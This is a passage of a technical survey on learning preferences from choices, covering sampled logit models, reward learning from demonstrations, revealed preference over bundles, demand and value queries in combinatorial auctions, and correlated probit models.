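Keane and Wasi also ignored W and found little harm. They simulated 200 people making 20 choices each from 60 options, and kept 20 or 10 of the options for the analysis. They tried three ways of describing how tastes vary. Most estimates showed no significant bias, and the biases that did appear were usually small, such as an estimate of 1.01 for a true weight of 1. One of the larger errors was an estimated standard deviation of 0.51 instead of 0.60, in a model with two types of consumer and samples of ten.

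They then analysed 4,123 shopping trips on which 129 households bought frozen pizza, with 72 to 96 types on sale in any week. In a model with normally distributed tastes, the average price weight was −1.22, −1.18 and −1.21 with samples of 20, 30 and 40 types. In the model that fitted best, which divides consumers into two groups, the price weight of the less price-sensitive group changed more over the same sample sizes, from −0.26 to −0.33 to −0.48. Comparing samples of different sizes also cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

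Dekker and colleagues found larger errors. In one of their simulations, each person made five choices from 100 options, of which the analyst kept ten. With 250 people, estimates of a weight whose true value was 1 averaged 1.04, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 53% of the simulated datasets. With 1,000 people, the estimates averaged 1.07 and the intervals contained the true value in only 27%. When the analyst used all 100 options, the average was 1.00 in both cases. Dekker and colleagues conclude that ten options are too few and that analysts should keep about a quarter of the set. Keane and Wasi may have seen less bias partly because their simulated people made 20 choices each, which reveal a person's own weights more precisely.

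Dekker and colleagues argue that W is unnecessary in a Bayesian method that estimates each person's weights along with the distribution of weights in the population. Given a person's weights, each choice follows an ordinary logit model, for which McFadden's correction is valid. But the method ignores the information that the sample itself contains about those weights. For example, a sample with curry probably belongs to a curry lover. Averaging over the individual weights gives the same likelihood as ignoring W, so in the café example this method would also converge to 91% curry lovers. The simulations are consistent with this objection, because quadrupling the number of people did not remove the bias.

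Domanski and von Haefen use a method that avoids the problem. It assumes that people fall into a few classes, each with its own weights, and alternates between two steps.

1. Use the full option set and the current weights to compute the probability that each person belongs to each class.
2. Fit a separate logit model for each class to the sampled options, counting each person's choices in proportion to that probability.

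In the café, a curry order from the full menu comes from a curry lover with probability 99%, and any other order comes from a random chooser. The estimated share of curry lovers is then 50%, which is correct. Only the first step uses the full normalising sum, and most of the computation is in the second. For the Wisconsin lakes, keeping an eighth of the sites saved 75% of the time and widened the intervals by 51%. The method can stop at a solution that is not the best, so the researchers ran it from ten starting points. With many classes and very small samples, it sometimes did not converge.

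### Choosing which options to sample

Paschalidis and colleagues tested different ways of sampling in a study of where people would like to move if they could. They used answers from five of the countries in the Gallup World Poll, with 199 possible destinations. Their model, a cross-nested logit, places similar destinations in overlapping groups, such as English-speaking countries and OECD members, and treats destinations in the same group as closer substitutes. Each destination's utility then has an extra term that depends on all the members of its groups. McFadden's formula does not remove this term, so they approximated it with a second sample.

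Random sampling worked badly when one destination dominated. For respondents in Mexico, the model fitted to all destinations predicted that 45.8% would choose the United States. The prediction was 52.5% with random samples of 40 destinations for each purpose, and 45.9% when popular destinations were more likely to be sampled. Favouring unpopular destinations gave no better results than random sampling.

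One complication is that Paschalidis and colleagues measured popularity from the same answers they used to fit the model. Dekker and colleagues note that analysts usually take sampling probabilities from earlier studies, so that these probabilities do not depend on the choices being analysed.

Sampling did not always save time either. For Austria, fitting the full model took 32 seconds. Fitting it with two samples of 20 destinations each took 7 to 10 seconds, depending on the sampling method, and with two samples of 40 each took 28 to 33. With 60 destinations in the first sample and all 91 grouped destinations in the second, fitting took over 99 seconds, because the program had to keep track of which destinations it had drawn for each person. With only 199 options, sampling saves little time unless the samples are small.

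### Option sets too large to list

Some normalising sums have a structure that allows a computer to find them exactly without listing the options. If the utilities of thirty dishes add up and there is no budget, the total weight of the billion or so possible meals, counting the empty one, is

$$(1 + w_1)(1 + w_2) \cdots (1 + w_{30}),$$

because expanding the product gives one term for every combination of dishes. The computer multiplies thirty factors instead of adding a billion terms. With a budget of €50 and prices in whole euros, it can go through the dishes one at a time and keep 51 running totals, one for each amount spent. This takes at most 1,530 updates. Customers who choose without noise, and so always pick the best affordable meal, raise a different computational problem.

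The same idea applies to learning from demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour towards robots as choices from an option set that nobody has written down. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen this over letting it continue. Someone who guides a robot through a task has chosen one trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, from all possible ones. If r(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ, meaning its value to the person, the probability of demonstrating it is

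$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\lambda r(\xi')}}.$$

This is a multinomial logit model whose options are trajectories. The constant λ measures how reliably the person chooses high-reward trajectories. When λ = 0, the person chooses at random.

Suppose that the café has a robot waiter, a floor of 100 tiles and four possible moves per step. A demonstration of 20 steps is a choice from 4²⁰ sequences of moves, or about 1.1 trillion. Many of these sequences reach the same tile at the same time and have the same possible continuations from there, so the computer can add up the continuations once for all of them. It starts at the last step and works backwards with the soft Bellman recursion,

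$$V_t(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \sum_a e^{\lambda \left[ r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s_a) \right]},$$

where r(s, a) is the reward for making move a on tile s, $s_a$ is the tile that the move leads to, and V is zero after the last step. The ordinary Bellman recursion takes the maximum over moves, and the soft version replaces this with a smooth function that includes all of them. Each of the 20 steps needs one update for every tile and move, for a total of 20 × 100 × 4 = 8,000. At the starting tile, λV₁ is the logarithm of the normalising sum over all 1.1 trillion sequences.

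An example with two-step routes shows why this gives the right answer. Suppose the first move is left or right, with weights $e^{\lambda r}$ of 2 and 1. The two options for the second move have weights 3 and 1 after going left, and 4 and 2 after going right. The four routes have weights 2 × 3, 2 × 1, 1 × 4 and 1 × 2, which add up to 14. Working backwards gives the same total, because the second-move weights add up to 4 on the left and 6 on the right, and 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 14. The recursion also gives the probability of each move. The person goes left with probability 8/14 and then makes the move of weight 3 with probability 3/4, so this route has probability 6/14, which is its weight divided by the total.

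### When the recursion does not apply

The recursion requires the total reward to be a sum of rewards for single steps, each depending only on that step's state and action. If the reward depends on which of ten tables the robot has already served, the state must record this, which multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024. With thirty tables, the recursion could need more updates than there are sequences of moves.

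The moves must also have predictable results. If the floor is wet and the robot sometimes slips, nobody can choose a trajectory in advance. A formula that compares whole trajectories would then treat good luck as part of the person's choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore models a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, each made after seeing the current state. The recursion still works if the average of $V_{t+1}$ over the possible next states replaces $V_{t+1}(s_a)$. In the café, this takes at most 100 times as much work, and much less if the robot can slip only to a neighbouring tile.

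A robot arm with seven joints and 100 possible positions for each has 100 trillion states, too many for the recursion. Jeon and colleagues list several approximations from earlier work. Some replace the reward near the demonstrated trajectory with a simpler function, for which the sum or integral has a formula. These can miss good trajectories that are very different from the demonstration. Another is importance sampling, in which the computer draws trajectories from a known distribution, divides the weight of each by its probability of being drawn, and averages the results. This estimate of the normalising sum is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, so using few draws biases the fit. McFadden's method avoids this bias in a plain logit model because the normalising sum cancels.

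This extra computation can be worthwhile because a choice from 4²⁰ sequences can provide up to 40 bits of information, while a pairwise comparison provides at most one. In an example by Jeon and colleagues, a robot must cross a room with a rug to reach a goal. If the person chooses between two routes that both reach the goal, their choice can show whether they mind the robot going over the rug, but not whether they care about the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could also have guided the robot somewhere else.

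But the advantage depends on how well people demonstrate. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when λ was high and less informative when it was low. Overestimating λ did more harm than underestimating it, because overestimating it made the robot treat people's mistakes as deliberate. They suggest estimating λ separately for each kind of answer by first asking people to pursue a known goal.

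### Assuming the wrong option set

The questioner in a pairwise comparison picks the two options and so knows what they are, but an analyst working from a demonstration or a sales record often has to guess what else the person could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan call choice set misspecification, can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

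Suppose the café runs out of curry on half of the days, but the analyst assumes that every customer had the full menu. On days with curry, the shares of curry, soup and salad are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. On the other days, soup gets 2/3 and salad 1/3. Overall, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the analyst estimates weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1 when the true ratio is 3 : 2 : 1. Soup appears to be twice as good as curry, although customers prefer curry. More orders only make the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking. In the same way, a robot that does not know a door is locked may conclude from a long detour that people dislike the room behind it.

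Omitting available options from a logit model can be harmless, and McFadden's method is built on doing so. It is harmful when which options are omitted depends on the choice and the analyst does not correct for this. For example, if an analyst listed curry as an option only when someone had ordered it, curry would never appear as a rejected option, and its estimated weight would grow without limit.

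People may also overlook available options. A shopper in front of ninety frozen pizzas might seriously consider only five, and treating the other 85 as rejected makes the same mistake as assuming that sold-out curry was on the menu. Domanski and von Haefen mention models that estimate which options people consider, but say these models face significant computational hurdles. If a shopper could have considered any subset of the ninety pizzas that includes the one they bought, there are 2⁸⁹ possible option sets for a single purchase.

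## Choices among bundles: the optimisation problem behind each answer

Suppose that the café sells three side dishes, a, b and c, for €2, €3 and €4. A customer with €5 to spend can afford any one of them, or a and b together. If they buy a and b, choose without error, and value a bundle at the sum of its dishes' values, then

$$v_a + v_b \ge v_c.$$

The purchase also implies that a and b together are worth at least as much as either one alone, but that is true of any dishes with non-negative values. The learner therefore gains one useful constraint, the same one it would get by asking the customer to compare the bundle of a and b with c.

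In general, write a bundle as a list x with a 1 for each item it contains and a 0 for every other item, so that its utility is v · x. If a customer chooses x* from the set X of affordable bundles, then

$$v \cdot x^* \ge v \cdot x \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Each of these inequalities restricts the values to a halfspace, as a pairwise comparison does. But 20 items can form 1,048,576 bundles, so one purchase can imply about a million inequalities. Many are redundant, as in the small example, but there is usually no quick way to tell which. If customers make mistakes, the inequalities can also contradict each other, and the learner needs a model of noisy choice with its normalising sum.

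### Testing a utility

Suppose a learner guesses that a, b and c are worth 1, 2 and 4. This guess contradicts the purchase, because c alone would be worth more than a and b together. With 20 dishes, the learner can test a guess by solving the customer's own optimisation problem instead of checking a million inequalities one by one. It looks for the meal that a customer with the guessed values would like best. If that meal is worth more than the one the customer bought, the guess is wrong. Otherwise, the guess satisfies every inequality.

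How hard it is to find the best option depends more on the rule that defines the options than on their number. A courier crossing a city may have more possible routes than anyone could list, but standard shortest-path algorithms find the quickest one in a fraction of a second. A manager who assigns 20 waiters to 20 tables has about 2.4 billion billion possible assignments, but a standard algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to 20³, or 8,000.

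Finding the best meal within a budget is NP-hard, and confirming that a given meal is the best is no easier. Suppose all values are whole numbers and we want to know whether any meal costing at most €50 is worth 100 or more. We can add an imaginary dish that costs €50 and is worth 99.5. This dish is the best purchase exactly when no ordinary meal is worth 100 or more, so a fast test of whether it is the best would also answer the original question.

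This is no obstacle for a real café. The method that added up the weights of all affordable meals can find the best meal just as quickly if, for each amount spent, it keeps the highest value instead of the total weight. The work grows in proportion to the budget, so the method becomes slow only when prices and budgets have many digits. When dishes affect each other's value or there are many other rules, learners usually rely on general integer-programming software, which is often fast but not guaranteed to be.

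### Finding a utility without listing the constraints

Finding a utility consistent with an answer can be much easier than checking whether a given one is. After a single purchase, the learner can assign the value 1 to every dish in the chosen meal and 0 to every other dish. No meal is then worth more than the chosen one, whatever the prices. Predicting the next purchase can be hard even when the customer's true values are known, because it requires finding the best meal at the new prices.

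The shortcut generally fails after several purchases with different budgets, because each purchase would need its own set of values. Constraint generation finds a single set that fits all the purchases.

1. Find values that satisfy the constraints collected so far. At the start there are none, except that the values are non-negative and add up to 1.
2. For each purchase, find the bundle that would be best with these values.
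3. If it is worth more than the bundle the customer bought, add the constraint that it must not be, and return to the first step.
4. If this happens for none of the purchases, stop.

The first step is a linear program. The second and third steps form a separation oracle, which finds a violated constraint or determines that none exists, without listing all the constraints.

Suppose the customer who bought a and b with €5 had only €4 on another day and bought c. The table shows one possible run.

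| Candidate values of a, b, c | Purchase contradicted | Constraint added |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | c with €4, since a would be better | $v_c \ge v_a$ |
| 0, 1, 0 | c with €4, since b would be better | $v_c \ge v_b$ |
| 0, 0, 1 | a and b with €5, since c would be better | $v_a + v_b \ge v_c$ |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | none | – |

The final values fit both purchases, but so do many others, such as 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. To predict new purchases, a learner therefore needs more data or a reason to prefer some consistent values to others.

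The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many bundles, but it may add a great many constraints first. The learner can avoid this by always testing the centre of gravity of the region of values that are still possible. Each violated constraint then removes at least 37% of the region's volume, so after 31 of them less than a millionth of the original volume is left, even if each purchase implies a million constraints.

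The exact centre of gravity is hard to compute, but the ellipsoid method uses an approximation that is easy to compute. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver used this method in 1981 to prove that a fast separation oracle is enough to solve a linear program in polynomial time, however many constraints it has. A learner can therefore find consistent values efficiently whenever the respondent's problem is easy, as it is for routes and assignments.

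If the respondent's problem is hard to solve, the learner can use a fast approximate solver as the oracle. If the solver finds a bundle worth more than the chosen one under the candidate values, those values do not fit the data. But the solver may miss such a bundle, and then the learner accepts values that it should have rejected.

### The Choice Perceptron

Showing the respondent only a few of the feasible bundles also keeps the inequalities manageable. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2017) studies a system that assembles k complete products, such as computers or travel plans, and asks the user to pick one. Each answer then implies only k − 1 inequalities. The system still has to solve a combinatorial problem to find good products to show.

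Their algorithm, the Choice Perceptron, describes each product y by a list of features φ(y) and estimates its utility as w · φ(y). After each answer it updates the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \phi(\bar{y}) - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{y \ne \bar{y}} \phi(y),$$

where ȳ is the chosen product, the sum covers the other products shown, and η is the step size. Suppose a café customer chooses curry with rice over soup with bread and salad with rice. With η = 1, the weight of curry rises by 1 and the weight of rice by 1/2, because rice was also in one of the two rejected meals. The weights of soup, bread and salad each fall by 1/2.

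When the model assigns the same utility to all k options, this step has the same direction as the gradient of the logit log-likelihood. A logit model's corrections get smaller as it assigns higher probability to the user's choices. The Choice Perceptron's corrections don't shrink in this way, but it doesn't need to compute choice probabilities.

Dragone and colleagues measure success by regret, the true utility of the best feasible product minus that of the best product shown. They assume only that users are more likely to choose a better option than a worse one, which is true of the Plackett–Luce model and many others. The expected average regret over T rounds is then at most

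$$\frac{\lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{2\beta/\eta + 4R^2}}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{2R\,\lVert w^* \rVert M}{T}.$$

w* is the vector of true weights, and R is the greatest length of a feature vector. M is the number of rounds in which the update is not expected to bring the weights closer to the true ones, and β limits how strongly the updates, on average, reinforce the model's existing weights. α compares the expected gain from an update with the shortfall of the worst product shown. The gain is the true utility of the chosen product minus the average of the others, and the shortfall is how far the worst product's true utility falls below that of the best feasible one.

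Once M has stopped growing, halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. But α can be very small when the options are almost equal. For example, a user with logit noise who chooses between the best product and one that is worse by 0.1 picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.005, or 5% of the shortfall. That makes α = 0.05 and the first term 20 times as large as with α = 1. The set size k does not appear in the bound, although it can affect α, β and M.

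Dragone and colleagues tested the Choice Perceptron on simulated users. With 256 possible products, it found good ones about as quickly as SetMargin or faster, and it used less computing time. SetMargin is an earlier method that also avoids listing the products. Two Bayesian methods that had to list all the products were much slower. In a test on custom computers, with thousands of feasible configurations, the Choice Perceptron did as well with pairs as SetMargin did with sets of three for one of the two groups of users.

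Larger sets did not always help. The hardest test involved trips between ten cities, described by 127 features. Sets of three gave clearly lower regret than pairs. Sets of four did even better for about 40 rounds and then became considerably worse. Dragone and colleagues suspect that the solver could not find good sets of four within its limit of 20 seconds, though raising the limit to 60 seconds did not help. They recommend four or five options when products are simple and two or three when they are complex.

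The simulated users in the first two tests also made few mistakes. Their feature weights were typically in the tens, and they chose the better of two products 99% of the time when the utilities differed by 5. We can therefore learn little from these tests about how well the method works with careless users.

### Learning from purchases at posted prices

A shop knows the prices and what people bought, but it usually cannot choose a few bundles for each customer to compare. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, study a buyer who faces new prices and a new budget every day, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The buyer can take any fraction of each good, which makes the buyer's problem easy. They buy all of the good that offers the most value per euro, then move on to the next best, until the money runs out.

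If the buyer takes a larger share of good i than of good j, then i must offer at least as much value per euro, so

$$\frac{v_i}{v_j} \ge \frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

For example, suppose a sack of rice costs €2 and a sack of beans €3. A buyer with €4 takes all the rice and two thirds of the beans, so rice is worth at least 2/3 as much as beans to them. On another day the prices are €4 and €3, and with €5 the buyer takes all the beans and half of the rice, so rice is worth at most 4/3 as much as beans. If rice then costs €5 and beans €3, the buyer will start with the beans. If both cost €3, we cannot tell from these two purchases which the buyer will choose first.

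Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps such lower and upper limits for every pair of goods and predicts with any values that lie within them. With n goods, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{n^2}{\delta} \log\frac{n^2}{\delta}$$

purchases to be wrong on at most a fraction δ of new days, with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduces the required number of purchases to the order of d/ε for d goods and an error rate of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, and proves that this is optimal. For ten goods and an error rate of 10%, that is about 100 purchases instead of 1,000, if both hidden constants are 1. The method looks for the smallest weights that score every chosen bundle at least 1 higher than every alternative. This is a support vector machine, a standard machine learning tool, with one constraint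 for each alternative.

The bound on the number of purchases also covers indivisible goods, but Balcan and colleagues do not promise an efficient algorithm for that case. A learner may therefore need no more data for a million bundles of indivisible goods than for divisible goods, but be unable to process the data quickly. The number of purchases needed is also of the same order as the number of noiseless pairwise comparisons needed with d features. With a similar number of answers, the learner can predict which of a million bundles a customer will buy, instead of which of two options they prefer.

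These guarantees assume that a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its goods. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that if any increasing utility function explains a finite list of purchases, then a concave one made of flat pieces also does. But Zadimoghaddam and Roth explain that a function that fits past purchases may be useless for predicting later ones. They cite a proof by Beigman and Vohra that no finite number of purchases is enough for reliable prediction if the learner assumes only that utility is increasing and concave.

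Echenique, Golovin and Wierman showed that if some utility function explains a list of purchases, then one that is easy to optimise also explains it. Such a function can match all the past purchases even if the buyer's real problem is intractable and the buyer solves it anyway. But in that case it cannot reliably predict new purchases, because optimising it would then be a fast way to solve an intractable problem.

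Some lists of purchases have no explanation. A natural repair is to discard the fewest purchases needed to make the rest consistent. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, proved that this problem can be solved in polynomial time with two goods and is NP-hard with three. It is closely related to finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons.

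### Value queries and demand queries

Auctioneers who sell several items at once can ask bidders more direct questions. In a value query, the auctioneer asks how much a bundle is worth to the bidder. In a demand query, the auctioneer gives a price for each item and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. The answer is the bundle that maximises v(x) − p · x, its value minus its price.

If item values add up and there is no budget limit, a bidder answers a demand query by taking every item worth more than its price. One answer about 20 items therefore shows whether each item's value is above or below its price, so the auctioneer can halve the range of possible values for all the items at once. If the values lie between €0 and €100, 14 demand queries determine all 20 to within a cent, while value queries would take 20, one for each item.

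With other preferences, value queries can be far less efficient than demand queries. Suppose that a café customer values every meal at €2 per dish, except for one combination of ten dishes, which is worth €21 instead of €20. A menu of 20 dishes allows 184,756 meals of ten dishes, and a value query about one of them reveals only whether that meal is the special one, so the café may have to ask about nearly all of them. A single demand query with a price of €2 per dish finds the special meal, because it is the only one worth more than it costs.

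Demand queries can also replace value queries. To find the value of curry with rice, the café first makes every other dish too expensive to buy and adjusts the price of curry until the customer is indifferent to buying it. It then makes curry free and adjusts the price of rice in the same way. The two prices add up to the value of the bundle. Liad Blumrosen and Noam Nisan proved that a polynomial number of demand queries can always replace a value query in this way, while replacing one demand query can take exponentially many value queries.

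They also showed that demand queries are enough to solve the allocation problem when bidders may receive fractions of bundles. The linear program for finding prices has a constraint for each combination of bidder and bundle. Bidders act as the separation oracle by naming their best bundle at the current prices, since each answer identifies that bidder's most violated constraint, if any is violated.

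An auctioneer can find the best division of n items between two bidders with n + 1 queries if one bidder values every bundle at the sum of its items' values. Blum, Jackson and colleagues attribute this method to Nisan in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*. The auctioneer asks this first bidder for the value of each item, uses these values as prices, and asks the second bidder what they would buy. The second bidder chooses the bundle whose value to them most exceeds its price, which is its value to the first bidder. Giving them that bundle and the first bidder the remaining items therefore maximises the total value. For 20 items this takes 21 queries, even if the second bidder has a different value for each of the about a million possible bundles.

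But some preferences remain hard to learn even with both kinds of query. Blum and colleagues arrange n items in a square grid. One bidder is satisfied with any complete row and the other with any complete column, but every row shares an item with every column, so both cannot be satisfied this way. Each bidder would also accept one large random bundle, and these two bundles together contain every item exactly once. The auctioneer can satisfy both bidders only by finding this division. Finding it with value queries takes at least about 510 questions on average for 100 items, and more than 500,000 for 400. Demand queries do not remove the exponential growth, because the random bundle contains about half the items, so at almost any prices some row or column is cheaper.

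A demand query is powerful because the respondent does the optimisation. The café finds the special meal with one question only if the customer already knows which meal it is or is willing to search through the combinations. A customer with a fixed budget has to solve a knapsack problem, and if they use a shortcut, the learner may draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a, b and c still cost €2, €3 and €4 and are worth 3, 1 and 5 to a customer with €5. If the customer starts with the best value per euro, they take a, and then b with the remaining €3. This bundle is worth 4, less than c alone, but the learner would conclude that a and b together are worth at least as much as c.

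### Auctions that learn from demand queries

Governments sell radio spectrum in combinatorial clock auctions, which consist mostly of demand queries. In each round the auctioneer posts a price for every type of licence, each bidder names the bundle they want, and the auctioneer raises the prices of licences that too many bidders want. These auctions can be slow. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) reports that Canada's 2014 sale took 108 rounds over 22 business days.

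*Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) uses each bidder's answers to train a neural network that predicts the bidder's value for any bundle. The training resembles constraint generation. For every past answer, the computer uses integer programming to find the bundle with the highest predicted surplus. If the bidder chose a different bundle, the computer adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two bundles' predicted surpluses. After training, it looks for prices at which the bidders' predicted choices exactly use up the supply.

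In simulations, this auction found such prices in 56% of cases in one type of market, compared with 3% for the ordinary clock auction. In two of the four types of market, it achieved a more valuable allocation after 50 rounds than the ordinary auction did after 100. Computing the next prices took under 45 minutes per round on average in every market, which is acceptable when a spectrum auction runs at most two rounds a day.

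Demand queries have a weakness when several identical items must have the same price. Suppose the café has ten identical portions left. A party values up to nine of them at €9 each, but all ten at €100 in total. Another customer values one portion at €100 and has no use for more. The best allocation gives nine portions to the party and one to the other customer, for a total value of €181. But at any price up to €10 per portion the party wants all ten, and at any higher price it wants none. An auction that considers only requested bundles can therefore achieve a total value of at most €100, or 55% of the maximum.

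A single value query about nine portions would solve the problem. Demand queries cannot replace value queries here, because that replacement requires a separate price for each item. In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) prove that in some markets demand queries alone, however many are used, achieve at most slightly over 50% of the possible value. Their auction therefore uses 40 demand queries followed by up to 60 value queries. The value queries follow a procedure from *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019), in which each bidder reports a value for the bundle they would receive in the allocation that currently looks best.

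The table shows the percentage of the possible value that each design lost in simulations. The multi-region market is modelled on the 2014 Canadian auction.

| Simulated market | Ordinary clock auction | Learning from 100 demand queries | Learning from 100 value queries | Learning from 40 demand and 60 value queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 9.60 | 1.77 | – | 0.00 |
| Local synergies | 17.44 | 8.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
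| Single region | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Multi-region | 7.53 | 6.94 | 7.77 | 4.81 |

Learning from value queries alone did best among the older designs in two of the markets and worst in the most realistic one. At the start, the auctioneer knows too little to pick relevant bundles, so it asks about random ones. Demand queries focus on bundles the bidder might actually buy. Asking the value queries before the demand queries increased the loss by up to five percentage points.

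In a separate test in the multi-region market, Soumalias and colleagues trained networks on 60 answers from one bidder and measured the average error for bundles that the bidder would choose at random prices. On a common scale, the error was 0.236 with value queries alone, 0.128 with demand queries alone, and 0.044 with 20 value queries and 40 demand queries. Much of the error with demand queries alone was a constant, which such queries cannot reveal. If a bidder always buys something, adding €10 to the value of every non-empty bundle would not change any of their answers to demand queries.

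Switching from demand queries to value queries can make the allocation worse. After the demand queries, the auctioneer knows only that a requested bundle is worth at least its price. If a bidder then reports the full value of one bundle, an allocation that includes it can displace a better one that the auctioneer still underestimates. In the multi-region market, the first value query reduced the value achieved by 7.3 percentage points. Soumalias and colleagues avoid this by first asking each bidder for the value of the bundle they would have received if the auction had ended after the demand queries.

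In all of these simulations, bidders answer every demand query perfectly. This is most plausible when each bidder wants one bundle and only has to decide whether it is worth its price. Paul Tosta and colleagues study this case with ten bidders, and the auctioneer already knows which bundle each one wants. They train a neural network in advance to set the next prices directly from the earlier answers. An older Bayesian method instead updates its estimates of the bidders' values and optimises the prices again in each round.

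On auctions that all the tested methods completed, the network needed between 4.6 and 8.0 rounds on average, depending on the type of market, and the Bayesian method needed between 3.3 and 4.9. The network needed fewer rounds in only one of the four types. It chose its prices faster, taking at most 35 milliseconds per auction, while the Bayesian method took roughly 300 to 900 times as long, or up to about half a minute. But bidders in an auction of this size may need hours to prepare each answer, so saving a round is worth far more than saving half a minute of computation.

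## When tastes vary: what pairs cannot reveal and what larger sets cost to fit

Suppose a café surveys its customers and finds that half prefer curry to soup, half prefer soup to salad, and half prefer curry to salad. The café still does not know how many will order salad when all three are on the menu. If tastes for the three dishes are unrelated, a third of the customers will. But if some people want a hot lunch and others don't, most of those who like curry also like soup. The two hot dishes then split the same customers, and salad's share can approach a half.

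A correlated probit model can describe such tastes with a mean utility for each dish and a covariance for each pair of dishes. Choices stay the same if we add the same amount to all of a customer's utilities or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive constant.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise probabilities never determine this model when there are three or more items. Whatever the true parameters are, infinitely many others give the same probability for every pair. In the simplest case, the café's survey, all the means are equal. The difference between any two utilities is then as likely to be positive as negative, so every pairwise probability is 1/2 whatever the correlations are, and salad's share of choices from the full menu could be anything from 0 to 50%.

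Pairs are more informative when some dishes are more popular than others, but they still don't determine how often customers choose each dish from the full menu. The probability of preferring curry to soup depends only on the ratio of the difference in mean utility to the standard deviation of the difference in utility, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Suppose 69% of customers prefer curry to soup, 69% prefer soup to salad, and 84% prefer curry to salad. Correlated probit models that match all three figures can predict that anywhere from 53% to 69% will order curry from the full menu.

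Pairwise probabilities cannot determine all the model's parameters because there are too few of them. After we remove the arbitrary shift and scale, a model of n dishes has (n² + n − 4)/2 unknown parameters but only n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, a shortfall of n − 2. For 200 dishes, there are 20,098 unknowns and 19,900 probabilities.

This limit applies when the café knows only what share of people prefer each option in each pair. If it also records who gave each answer, and each customer's tastes are stable, three pairwise answers from one customer reveal their ranking of three dishes. Rankings from enough customers provide all the information that the shares leave out. The limit matters most when answers are anonymous, when each person answers only one or two questions, or when tastes change from day to day.

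### Recovering correlations from sets of three

Best-of-three choices supply the missing information. Combined with pairwise probabilities, they give the probability of every ranking of three dishes. For example,

$$P(\text{curry} > \text{soup} > \text{salad}) = P(\text{soup over salad}) - P(\text{soup from all three}),$$

because anyone who prefers soup to salad but does not order soup from the full menu must like curry best. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these ranking probabilities determine the whole correlated probit model, up to shift and scale. Their proof needs the pairs as well. With only three dishes, the choices from the full menu provide just two independent numbers, and there are four unknowns.

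We can picture the argument as a triangle with a dish at each corner. The length of each side is the standard deviation of the difference in utility between the two dishes it connects, and the angles reflect how these differences are correlated. When the means are equal, the angles follow directly from the shares on the full menu:

$$\text{angle at a dish} = 180^\circ - 360^\circ \times \text{its share}.$$

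If curry and soup each get 30% of the orders and salad gets 40%, the angles at curry and soup are 72° and the angle at salad is 36°. The side between curry and soup is then 0.62 times as long as the other two, so customers' utilities for curry and soup differ less from each other than from their utility for salad. If the three shares are equal, the triangle is equilateral.

When the means are unequal, the calculation first uses the pairwise probabilities to find the ratio of each difference in means to its standard deviation. Once these ratios are known, the probability of a suitable group of rankings either always rises or always falls as each angle increases, so each probability corresponds to exactly one angle.

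Angles determine a triangle's shape but not its size. To add pizza, the questioner finds the triangle for curry, soup and pizza, then scales it so that its curry–soup side is as long as the one in the first triangle. Repeating this for the rest of the catalogue puts all the triangles on the same scale.

With real answers, each triangle is slightly wrong, and the errors add up as the scale passes from one triangle to the next. Using every set of three would also take far too many questions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore propose an estimator with four steps.

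1. Choose the triples to ask about. For each dish, arrange all the other dishes in a balanced binary tree, and combine the dish with every two neighbours in its tree. For 200 dishes this gives at most 39,600 triples out of a possible 1,313,400. A short chain of triangles, whose length grows like log n, connects any two sides.
2. Collect many rankings of each triple, and use their frequencies to estimate the shape of its triangle.
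3. Solve a linear program to find the covariances that match all the triangles as closely as possible.
4. Solve a second linear program to find the means.

### The number of answers and the results on real data

The estimator runs in polynomial time. If the average variance is scaled to 1, it finds every mean and covariance to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

$$C\,\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\gamma^{-24}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\log^6\frac{n}{\gamma\varepsilon}$$

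answers, where C is a constant and each answer is a complete ranking of three items. γ is the smallest probability of any ranking of any three items. Since three items have six rankings, γ is at most 1/6, and then $\gamma^{-24}$ is already about 4.7 billion billion. The bound therefore shows how the number of answers grows with n and ε, but it is useless for planning a survey.

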